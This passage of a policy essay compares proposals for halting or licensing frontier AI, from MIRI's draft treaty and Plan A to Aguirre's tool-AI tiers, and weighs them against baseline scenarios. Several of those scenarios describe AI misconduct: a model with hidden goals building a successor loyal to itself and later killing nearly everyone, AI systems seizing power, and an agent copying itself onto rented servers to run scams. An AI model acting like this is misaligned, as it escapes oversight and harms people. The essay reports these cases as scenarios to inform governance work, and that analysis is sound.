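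Both texts allow exceptions for specialised models. MIRI explains that under the November draft, the technical body may authorise some specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. In the book's text, the council can authorise runs even above 10²⁴ FLOP by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer can go ahead if the agency neither responds within thirty days nor asks for more time. States have 120 days to find their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites. The text acknowledges that the people who wrote it are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

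MIRI suggests a sequence of steps toward the November draft, which it doesn't expect governments to adopt all at once. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips and research. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. After testing inspection methods together, they would negotiate binding limits, and other countries would join.

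*If Anyone Builds It* advises against smaller steps that leave AI development running because, it argues, the situation is already out of hand. The November draft accepts a gradual approach for political reasons, but its own arguments show that this makes a later halt harder to verify, since chips spread to more places and states may build secret data centres while governments build trust.

### The world after a halt

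No one has written a year-by-year story of such a world. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked out any rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as his group's. He would like people to do so, because a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties if its supporters have never worked through it step by step.

Scher and colleagues describe a fairly modest halt. People keep using the AI they have, and companies continue to build systems for particular applications. Chips stay in monitored sites while researchers work on alignment and governments address unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. The halt lasts until certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research.

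The rest has to be inferred. The best general AI systems would be those that companies trained before the agreement, and this could last for decades. New models would be unlikely to overtake them, though they could come reasonably close to some systems of 2025, since DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took only four to five times the permitted compute. AI would still become somewhat more useful as people found better ways to use it. The draft's limits on training could give owners of the old models lasting monopolies, because no newcomer could legally match their products.

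Scher and colleagues list five downsides of their agreement. The first, which they don't quantify, is that the world forgoes whatever good more capable AI would have done.

They also admit that the agreement creates some routes to authoritarian power, because governments would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and keep track of researchers. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their main defence is still that a race would concentrate power more. That would happen only if somebody aligned a superintelligence, which they think developers are not on course to do. If they are right, the main danger of a race is extinction, and it matters less whether a race or an agreement is more likely to lead to dictatorship.

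The third downside they list is that the United States would give up its technological lead. It would certainly lose the chance to extend that lead, but a halt could also preserve it. If the best models at the time of signing were American, Chinese companies could not legally train equally good ones. This could make it hard to persuade China to sign. An enforced tie would appeal to the country that is behind, but the draft would keep that country behind for as long as the halt lasts, unless the two sides also agreed to share existing models.

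Inspection could also leak sensitive information, since American and Chinese inspectors would work at the same sites and the technical body would examine developers' code. Supervised access and rules against copying reduce this risk but don't remove it. Finally, the agreement would impose losses on industry and financial markets. The losses could be large, because investors have paid for data centres and shares expecting better models.

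### Plan S and the chip factories

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, including an indefinite halt called Plan S, which it only sketches. In a discussion of the project's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one of the authors explained that he went into less detail on the alternatives and left their endings ambiguous. The authors think Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

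The blogger hardlyworking1 summarizes their reasons for preferring Plan A in *Executive summary*. They think a halt would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. A halt also couldn't stop every covert project, and the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that one of them would build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues take both dangers seriously but see them as reasons for better inspection and enforcement.

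A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A shouldn't take the more drastic step of dismantling the chip supply chain. Under his proposal, China, the United States and its allies would destroy many of the existing AI chips and the factories that make them. They would also destroy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and disperse the engineers who know how to build these machines. If the agreement then collapsed, a new race would take 10 to 20 years to get going, and diplomats could use that time to revive the agreement.

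Scher and colleagues give a similar figure of a decade or more. They still chose to keep the chips, because they want people to continue using existing AI and think a milder agreement is more politically feasible. In return, they accept a shorter warning time, since a state that left the agreement would already have the hardware it needed.

A Plan A author replied to the reader that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more dangerous. A secret project with 100,000 chips matters little when the world is full of data centres, but without them, it might by 2040 have found algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient as those of 2030 and be a few years from automating AI research.

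The reader wasn't convinced. He put the chance that spies would discover such a project at more than 70%, and expected that governments serious enough to destroy their own factories would then bomb it. He also said that AI chips probably wear out after about five years, so a project that went into hiding in 2030 would have little working hardware by 2040 unless it could secretly make more. Even a successful project would have no large robot industry to take over. These are good objections, but they depend on neither the US nor the Chinese government running the covert project itself. The reader thought both would be too afraid of AI to try. Another participant disagreed and argued that each side could still gain power by secretly going a little further than the other.

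Dismantling would also hurt people who have no interest in AI. Plan A describes a population that had "learned to live without computers", while the reader expected no huge effects outside the AI industry. The harm depends largely on which factories the governments destroy, which neither specified. The reader guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as announcing the destruction of the supply chain would, because investors would doubt that the initial pause would ever end. If that's roughly right, Plan A would face some of the same political resistance, but nobody has modelled this.

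### Is more capable AI needed to make AI safe?

Supporters of a negotiated slowdown generally assume that superintelligence will come sooner or later. Plan A's team told Axios that humanity can't stave it off but can slow it down enough to be ready. On this view, the delay a treaty provides is valuable mainly for the work done during it, and AI at the level of human experts could do far more of that work than people could. A halt that collapsed after fifteen years with alignment still unsolved would have achieved much less. Kokotajlo, who told Semafor "We're not exactly de-growthers", also wants the economic benefits along the way.

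Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to rely on AI for alignment research. The first systems as capable as people may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be either aligned already or safe to use despite being hostile. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely, and even if one were true, it would be hard to be sure of it. They grant that the plan might work if developers had a detailed method and were much more careful than they are today, but they don't want to bet humanity on it.

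Plan A answers the first objection with its five-year pause, but it answers the problem of being sure less well. A halt also has to lead to a solution eventually, and people would have to do most of the work. Human researchers may need more than a decade, as Kokotajlo believes, or far longer. Existing AI systems could help them, but nobody knows how much.

Some opponents of slow scaling think that alignment research doesn't need better AI. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion hopes for progress from theorists such as those at MIRI, whose work needs very little compute and probably won't need much for several decades. He would like the world to have as few chips as possible, because he thinks they help only dangerous research. He puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the big laboratories carry on roughly as they have. At those odds, almost any delay is worthwhile.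 People who think the laboratories can make steady progress on safety would see the same policy as taking away the laboratories' most useful tool.

People also disagree about whether governments could, in practice, slow AI down gradually. Plan A requires regulators to hold back new algorithms while companies keep improving their systems. The reader who proposed dismantling the factories answered with a short story in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator has spoken to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later there are signs that the method makes AI more inclined to scheme against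 its users, and the president has to decide whether to threaten war over a rising test score. The reader concluded that regulators could slow algorithms by a factor of two at most.

He invented the story, so it isn't evidence about real regulators, but it identifies a difficulty. Inspectors enforcing a ban on all large training runs have a fairly clear question to answer, whereas under a speed limit they must judge every new method. According to another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, Plan A co-author Romeo Dean agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulation, which partly concedes that publishing all research won't be enough. The halt has a similar problem, though, because the technical body must still decide which research is too close to general AI.

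A contributor to AI 2040 prefers either Plan S or a compromise he calls Plan A*. Under Plan A*, governments would sharply restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue, because chips are easier to control than ideas. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of Plan A's authors ranks Plan A* among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

### Would people use the extra decades well?

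The case for a long halt is stronger if the world is likely to become wiser or more peaceful in the meantime. The reader who wants to dismantle the factories finds it plausible that the next hundred years will bring as much progress towards democracy and peace as Europe has made since 1926. He would feel much better about resuming AI development if China and the United States were then on terms like those of France and Germany today. But Europe also fought the Second World War in that period, which makes the comparison less reassuring than he intends. A halt would have to last through a similar crisis to bring the benefits he expects.

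One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks the extra time from a halt should mainly be used to raise human intelligence, for instance through genetic engineering. He compares making an irreversible decision about superintelligence now to making one while drunk. He suspects that we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Smarter people might find the solution, or a way to avoid needing one.

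One Plan A author replied that he doubts this could happen in time. He says that raising a whole population's average intelligence by a large amount would take at least two generations, and he considers it very unlikely even within sixty years. He also questions whether smarter people would be more cautious, since many of those now racing to build superintelligence are highly intelligent. Enhanced people might race faster. He thinks a few decades could help in other ways, such as by allowing better public debate, monitoring that protects privacy, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. But he sees just as many ways for the world to end up less prepared than it is now.

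## What does a world of licensed tools look like?

Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement both limit how capable general AI may become. Other proposals would let people build very capable AI as long as it remains a tool. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that such tools can give people almost everything they want from AI without anyone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A tool may have one or two of these properties, but a system with all three could replace people outright.

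### From one limit to a system of licences

An earlier and much simpler proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have states ban every AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems that take between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were taking precautions, such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. States would review the limits at least once a year and lower them as algorithms improved. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

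The treaty forbids developing, possessing or using such systems. GPT-4 was already over the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw a product it was selling. A single limit for all systems is easy to check, but it applies equally to a chatbot and a tumour detector.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), from ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, is more elaborate. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. Researchers would use the time to work out how to build transformative AI that people can control.

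In a brief for governments, ControlAI asks each country to turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A company would need one to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. A data centre operator would need another for computers that reach 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly a hundred H100 chips. The third would cover new applications that substantially extend what a licensed model can do. Some abilities, such as replicating without authorisation, would be illegal whatever the model's size. China is one of the two countries whose compliance matters most, but a politically independent regulator may be hard to set up there because the ruling party oversees the regulators.

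*A Narrow Path* proposes a rule forbidding AI systems from improving other AI systems. On LessWrong, a reader objected that this would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Its authors replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", which computers discover by mathematical optimisation, and not to code that people write. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful modern AI are found systems. The exemption therefore protects ordinary software but little of what the AI industry makes.

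Aguirre also endorses that plan. He describes it as more centralised than his own, because all frontier development would go through a single international body, and he thinks it would need even more political will.

| Proposal | Supervision starts at | Ban starts at | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | States, then an international agency |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for a data centre | Certain dangerous abilities, at any size | Independent national regulators |
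| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | National authorities; only an international agreement can lift the caps |

The training ban in the last row starts at a threshold a thousand times higher than the one in the first row, while MIRI's 2025 draft returned to 10²⁴. Aguirre set his cap above every model that existed when he wrote, so no company would have had to withdraw a product. He concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless the cap is quite low. He intends his caps to stop superintelligence and relies on other rules to stop AGI.

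### Which combinations need permission

Those rules depend on how many of the three properties a system has. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. A system is strongly general if it can handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, as GPT-4 can. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has only this third property.

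| Tier | System | To train it | To release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | A safety case and independent audits, approved wherever people can use the system |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Guarantees of bounded risk and controllability, with an off switch that nobody can remove |
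| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. In the third tier it must include guarantees, by which Aguirre means a numerical probability of failure and a justification for it, as in other fields where safety is critical. He considers systems built by today's methods unpredictable even in principle, so the third tier amounts to a ban until someone invents a more predictable kind of AI. He hopes for programs with mathematically proven properties, but so far researchers can write these only when the programs are short and the properties simple.

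The second tier could also be expensive because a company that offered one model in a hundred countries would need a hundred approvals, unless the countries agreed to accept one another's.

How much the cap on speed restrains an AI system depends on how the system works. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model like the original GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person, so the cap allows at least ten thousand times that rate. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to keep up with a person on a set of abstract puzzles. The cap would therefore hold o3 to human speed on those puzzles, but a more efficient version could go faster.

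Such laws can take years to pass. The European Union's AI Act came into effect about three and a half years after it was proposed, so Aguirre would start with liability. Companies that built or ran AI with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove they were at fault. The law already treats harm from explosives and wild animals this way. Executives could also face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or by staying at or below a tenth of the compute caps.

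He hopes that companies would then choose not to build AGI. This should work for harms that a court can compensate, but less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. He agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks.

All these thresholds and tiers apply to particular AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the developer instead, once its annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold. Regulators could also look at how a company protects its algorithmic secrets, or whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. Such a rule would be harder to avoid by splitting work among several smaller models.

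### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that only designs proteins. The model outperforms human experts, but because it is narrow and chemists decide which of its designs to make, it falls in the first tier and needs no permission for training. Compute limits would hardly affect it either. Aguirre cites estimates that AlphaFold used roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. Even Miotti's threshold for supervision is higher than that.

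The difficulty is misuse, since a model that can design medicines may also be able to design toxins. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. Regulators would therefore need a list of dangerous subjects as well as a count of each system's properties.

Now suppose a company gives a coding agent a product description on Friday and collects the finished program on Monday. The agent works at an expert level without supervision. Its developer would have a weak case for calling it narrow because it only writes code, since code can do almost anything a computer can do and developers build such agents from general language models. Aguirre counts advanced coding assistants as tools, but this agent would be in the third tier. If an AI company used it to write training software, that could also break the rule in *A Narrow Path* against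 AI improving AI.

The company could keep the agent legal by having a person approve every step. If the agent took 2,000 steps over the weekend and each took a minute to review, approval would take about 33 hours, and the company would lose much of what it had gained.

A medical adviser is harder to classify because its tier depends on what the hospital lets it do. If it recommends treatments and doctors decide, it is an expert system for one field and belongs in the first tier. If it orders drugs and scans by itself, it is also autonomous and belongs in the second. The software could be identical in both cases, and a hospital could switch between them by changing a setting. A version built on a general chatbot might belong in the third tier.

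Aguirre's definition closes this gap by counting a system as autonomous if somebody could easily make it so. But the harmless adviser then needs the same audits as the one that prescribes. No definition of the software can ensure that doctors review its recommendations. A doctor who has to sign two hundred a day may stop reading them, and the adviser then controls the treatment while it is still legally a tool.

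### Science and daily life

Scientists would keep their jobs and have much better instruments. Aguirre says that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, because it already has human ones who would make good use of powerful tools. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer might use half to train a general model and half to specialize it in one field. The model would then have superhuman skill in that field and nearly human ability elsewhere. Developers could also combine several AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can follow. The combined system might be general and highly capable even if no component were close to AGI.

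He admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss. RAND's comparison of Tool World and Agent World suggests that growth could also be much lower.

Aguirre still expects AI tools to displace huge numbers of workers over a period of years, though they would replace fewer whole jobs than AGI would. He relies on modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and others, in which wages rise as machines take over more parts of each job, but collapse once machines can do all of it. Restricting AI to tools would be meant to keep automation below that point, while wages are still rising. Even then, he thinks society would probably need some form of basic income or shared assets.

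The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025), by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, includes an exploratory scenario of a tool-based world in 2035. National and regional funds in this scenario own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and they pay dividends to citizens. This is more automation than the word "tool" suggests, but it fits within Aguirre's boundary, which allows a factory robot to be autonomous and highly skilled as long as it is narrow.

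People would probably have personal assistants too. Aguirre would like these to have a legal duty to put their users first, as a lawyer does. He also imagines asking a whole city a question and getting an answer that draws on the views of millions of residents. Scams, addictive personalised content and political manipulation would remain, because none of them requires AGI. He says society could "maybe" manage such tools.

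The public would also lose its current freedom to download powerful models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so Aguirre would restrict the release of powerful models much as governments restrict details of nuclear technology. This would leave more power with the licensed companies. He suggests AI developed by governments and nonprofits as a counterweight, but says the world urgently needs real examples of it.

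### Do tools turn into agents?

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the main objection to this kind of policy in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that firms that use agents will tend to beat firms that don't, because an agent can act at once while a tool has to wait for a person. Branwen also argued that agents would be better than tools even at answering questions, because an AI that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question, and when to consult a database or run a program.

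Results from later AI systems partly support him. Aguirre reports that GPT-4o scored 56% on a test of doctorate-level science questions, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. Human experts averaged 70%. The reasoning models did better largely because they work through many intermediate steps before answering. They can do this without any power over the outside world, so a tool could have much of the advantage Branwen describes. But a system that has learned to plan its own reasoning may need only access to an email account or a bank account to become an agent.

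Aguirre comes close to conceding this when he writes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that people can't easily make autonomous. In his list of abilities that AI still lacked, he gave a 90% chance that human-level agency would come from combining existing models with known techniques. His definition of an autonomous system includes any that somebody could easily make autonomous. Almost any expert-level general model would then fall into the third tier, and hardly any system would have the permitted combination of generality and intelligence. He suggests training models to plan only a short way ahead, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either might work, but both would make the product less useful and give competitors without the restriction an advantage.

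Advocates answer the economic argument by saying that governments can change which product is more profitable. An agent that saves a firm a million dollars is a bad purchase if its developer has to charge two million to cover unlimited liability. Aguirre adds that compute caps would make building one enormous model less attractive, giving developers more reason to build systems from parts that people understand. This seems right within one legal system, but it fails if another large country allows agents, so the policy needs an international agreement almost as much as a halt does.

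Advocates also say that the restriction need not be permanent. Aguirre argues that nearly everybody could still enjoy the benefits of AGI if people waited until they could build it safely, whereas a rushed mistake might be irreversible. The Foresight Institute reported that nearly every expert it interviewed preferred a tool-based future, at least for the near term. A reader replied that only one of 39 people in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had chosen a ban on agents. Foresight answered that people mostly saw tools as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to a permanent one. Neither result is strong evidence of public opinion, because the reader's question implied a permanent ban and Foresight's contributors included Aguirre himself.

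### What the rule would have to withdraw in 2026

When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, AI companies were calling 2025 the "year of the agent". OpenAI had only recently introduced Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, and Deep Research, which searches the internet in many steps and writes a report. A tool-only rule at that time would mainly have stopped products that companies were still planning. Coding agents spread quickly in early 2026, so the rule would now take working products away from their users.

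How many products would be affected depends on how the law defines autonomy. If the law defines it by what a system has permission to do, companies could switch off unsupervised coding and browsing on their own servers and keep their chatbots. If the law defines it by what somebody could easily make the system do, as Aguirre does, the most capable chatbots would also need third-tier licences, and no developer could qualify for one.

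In June 2026 the Trump administration set a precedent for withdrawing AI already in use when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the executive order behind this system, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Security agencies are to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the scheme, give the government access for up to thirty days before release, and help choose which partners get it early.

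This is part of what a world of licensed tools would need, but it sorts AI differently. An agent that ran a firm's accounts unsupervised for a week could pass a safety test for hacking ability, while a passive model that explained how to break into a network might not. Companies can also withdraw only the models they run on their own servers. Someone who has already downloaded a capable model can connect it to agent software at home, and the developer can't take it back.

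## What do the same exercises expect without an agreement?

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. A treaty that delays a cure for cancer by ten years looks like a terrible loss if companies would otherwise build superintelligence safely, but a small one if superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone. Anyone arguing about restriction therefore needs a baseline, meaning the future they expect if governments reach no agreement. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of", so its case depends on the alternatives being worse.

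### The two endings of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the baseline scenario in *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and they scrapped many versions. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. China responds by nationalising its AI research and giving a single group almost half of the country's AI compute.

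The endings diverge in late 2027, when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, governments come to depend on the successor's advice, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone, leaving no human in power.

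In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors added this branch later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It is a poor example of a restricted world, because the leading company, OpenBrain, slows down at the right moment but only briefly. It still builds superintelligence in 2028, this time one that obeys, and the few people who command it have more power than anyone before them.

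*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The ending shows that survival is possible in theory, but it isn't a plan. Kokotajlo also thinks winning such a race is dangerous in itself. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he pointed out that a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, because they are little use in domestic politics. Superintelligence would be extremely effective there, so an American victory could still end American democracy.

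### Plans B, C and D

AI 2040 gives its American president three options that involve neither a deal with China nor a shutdown. They start from the same crisis as Plan A, so comparing Plan A with them is fairer than comparing it with the older story.

Under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the time it gains for safety work. If this succeeds, the American government ends up with the most capable AI and no serious rival. The paper describes the plan as fragile. China could retaliate, and a US government focused on beating China would be tempted to cut corners on safety. Plan B would then become an ordinary race between two countries that had already attacked each other. Even if the plan went well, the president would eventually have to choose between war and handing control to AI, and the paper recommends refusing both.

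Plan C is to spend part of the lead on safety. It doesn't require China's consent, but it provides very little time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. It is earlier than AI 2040, and its letters don't quite match. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years for safety work. A determined American government could secure one to three years, and a leading company using only its own lead would have two to nine months. The company would then hand over to AI systems quickly, and the result could be "janky".

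If alignment proved easy, whoever led at the start of Plan C would probably still lead at the end, with few outside checks. If it proved hard, the leader would have to choose between continuing with unsafe systems and letting a rival overtake it. Kokotajlo's view that months are too few counts against this plan.

Plan D is to race. Companies fully automate AI research in 2030, about a year after the president's choice, and build superintelligence by early 2031. This happens in the same way as in the race ending of AI 2027, but later. Power passes first to a few companies and whichever officials can influence them, and then, if the systems are misaligned, to the systems. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. A race encourages the opposite order, because the first company to automate its own research moves ahead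 of the others.

The comparison with Plan A is somewhat uneven because Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while many of Plan B's failures come from bad ones. The comparison partly corrects for this by including a well-executed Plan B, which still ranks below both Plan A and an indefinite shutdown. But Plan C would also go better under a careful president, and a careless one could ruin Plan A.

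### MIRI's three alternatives to a halt

Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other directions the world could take, and rate how much of each danger they involve.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

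In the national project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher base this on published visions by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Misuse is unlikely because few people have access to the technology. But Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for the project, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, aligning its systems and preventing a power grab by its own leaders. For illustration, if the project had a 90% chance of meeting each challenge independently, it would have about a 48% chance of meeting all seven. A project that succeeded would leave the American government, or whoever controlled it, in charge of the world's most powerful technology.

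Light-touch regulation leaves development to private companies. It brings economic benefits quickly and, as the default, is the easiest to implement. Barnett and Scher say they haven't seen a credible account of how it could remain stable. They expect companies to release very capable models for anyone to download, which would help people make biological weapons, and they think such weapons are easier to make than to defend against. They also expect governments to intervene once AI matters for military power, an expectation supported by the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Light-touch regulation may therefore be a stage before some other arrangement rather than a lasting alternative to restriction.

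In the third scenario, countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. A government has reason to fear that a rival building superintelligence might lose control of the system, or might keep control and use it against others. Either fear would justify threatening to disrupt the project. If all sides believe the threats, they hold back without signing anything, and no country dominates. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, and one version of it is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

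Barnett and Scher mainly question whether this would be stable. Countries must be able to see and disrupt one another's progress, so security at AI projects has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. That may be possible while frontier training takes many thousands of chips in known places. If training came to need far fewer chips, a government could no longer be sure what its rivals were doing, and it might attack on a mistaken suspicion.

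AI develops slowly under the threat of sabotage, even though no treaty limits it. If this were the alternative to a halt, halting would give up less progress than if the alternative were a race, and much of the benefit would come from making war less likely.

The ratings are the opinions of Barnett and Scher, who both favour a halt. They also seem to apply to a halt that governments have already established, since "difficult to implement" is listed separately as a drawback. A full comparison would have to include the case where negotiations fail after the more cautious countries have already slowed down.

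### Five futures from a European think tank

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, presents five scenarios without assuming disaster. They differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and in how many organisations control it, and each has two endings.

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Investment collapses, but cheap and useful AI spreads gradually | Hackers remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and cyberattacks multiply |
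| Big AI | AI agents raise growth modestly, and a European company competes with American ones | Five American companies dominate, and some suspend services in Europe over its regulations |
| Diplomacy | A treaty licenses advanced AI, and world growth reaches 7% a year | The United States and China restrict new releases, then loosen the limits out of rivalry |
| Arms race | China invades Taiwan, and automated forces fight faster than people can decide | A nuclear standoff leads to a truce on military AI between hostile blocs |
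| Take-off | Well-behaved AI systems run a rich and healthy world | AI systems assassinate leaders and seize control, and humanity dwindles in enclaves |

Only one of the ten endings has AI permanently taking the world from humanity, though such a count is no guide to probability.

The plateau would still be disruptive. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that existing systems are capable enough to change work, education and politics even if they never improve. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes software development and cybersecurity as already transformed. A plateau that began now would leave those changes in place.

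In six of the ten endings, governments impose new legal limits on powerful AI. These include both endings of the Diplomacy scenario and the truce after the nuclear standoff. In the other three, governments act against freely downloadable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, in one case only after hackers have done great damage. Without a negotiated agreement, countries may therefore still restrict AI a good deal, but late and each acting alone. There is already a real example, as *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that slowdowns followed the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model.

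Improvised restrictions can also be harsher than negotiated ones. In the truce that ends the arms race, inspectors can't reliably tell whether a data centre is serving customers or secretly improving a model, so governments impose sweeping limits on commercial AI, and markets crash. People lose most of the economic benefit of AI and still live under the constant threat of war. Compared with this future, a treaty agreed earlier might increase the benefits people got from AI.

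The think tank suspects that serious cooperation will become possible only after serious incidents. In its Diplomacy scenario, a user tells an AI agent to make quick profits. The agent copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams. The sum is small, but the incident frightens governments into holding a summit and jointly funding safety research. If cooperation does work this way, restriction follows a period of unrestricted development, and the agreement comes only after some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

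### How the baseline changes the comparison

If AI levels off, a treaty with a high ceiling should prevent little and sacrifice little, because nobody can build the systems it forbids. A low limit would prevent more and sacrifice more. The largest models in the plateau scenario take well over 10²⁷ FLOP to train, more than a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. Plan A's ceiling would hardly affect them, but MIRI's limit would stop companies from training models like them. It could also have stopped somebody from training the model that the hackers misuse.

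Restriction gives up the most if AI advances quickly and remains safe. The happier Take-off ending is such a world, and RAND's Agent World is its closest economic counterpart. Growth reaches double digits in the Take-off ending, compared with 7% in RAND's licensed world, so licensing would lower annual growth by at least three percentage points. These figures come from stories, not from a model. But many people in the faster world withdraw from public life because they no longer understand how the world works, and by 2032 humanity chooses to slow down anyway to decide what kind of future it wants.

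Restriction is worth most if AI would otherwise advance quickly and kill everyone. The growth it gives up matters little in that case, because nobody would have lived to enjoy it for long. A treaty that delayed a fatal superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 would give everyone ten more years, even if researchers learned nothing in that time. Restriction is worth somewhat less in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where people survive and grow rich, and the main thing a treaty could prevent is rule by a small committee. The treaty would help only if its own institutions didn't concentrate power in the same way.

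Scott Alexander's case for Plan A depends heavily on what he expects to happen without it. In *Introducing Plan A*, he describes the choice as nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 without the plan or cancer cures in 2035 with it. Someone could agree with him about everything that happens under the treaty but expect that, without it, safe superintelligence would arrive in 2031 and cancer cures in 2032. They might then reject the treaty because it would mean three more years of deaths.

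Governments would have to choose before they knew which baseline was right. The two endings of the Take-off scenario share a history until early 2030, and by then AI systems already run whole organisations. In the ending where those systems seize power, most safety researchers believe until the last moment that they have solved alignment.

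## What benefits are given up?

Restricting AI means giving up whatever more capable AI would have produced, and nobody has measured this loss well. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) asks how much the world would lose for each year that developers stopped or slowed frontier training, and says the question lacks a great analysis. The RAND report by Sytsma comes closest to an answer, estimating how much output a rich country like the United States would forgo by keeping AI as a tool.

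### How RAND's model works

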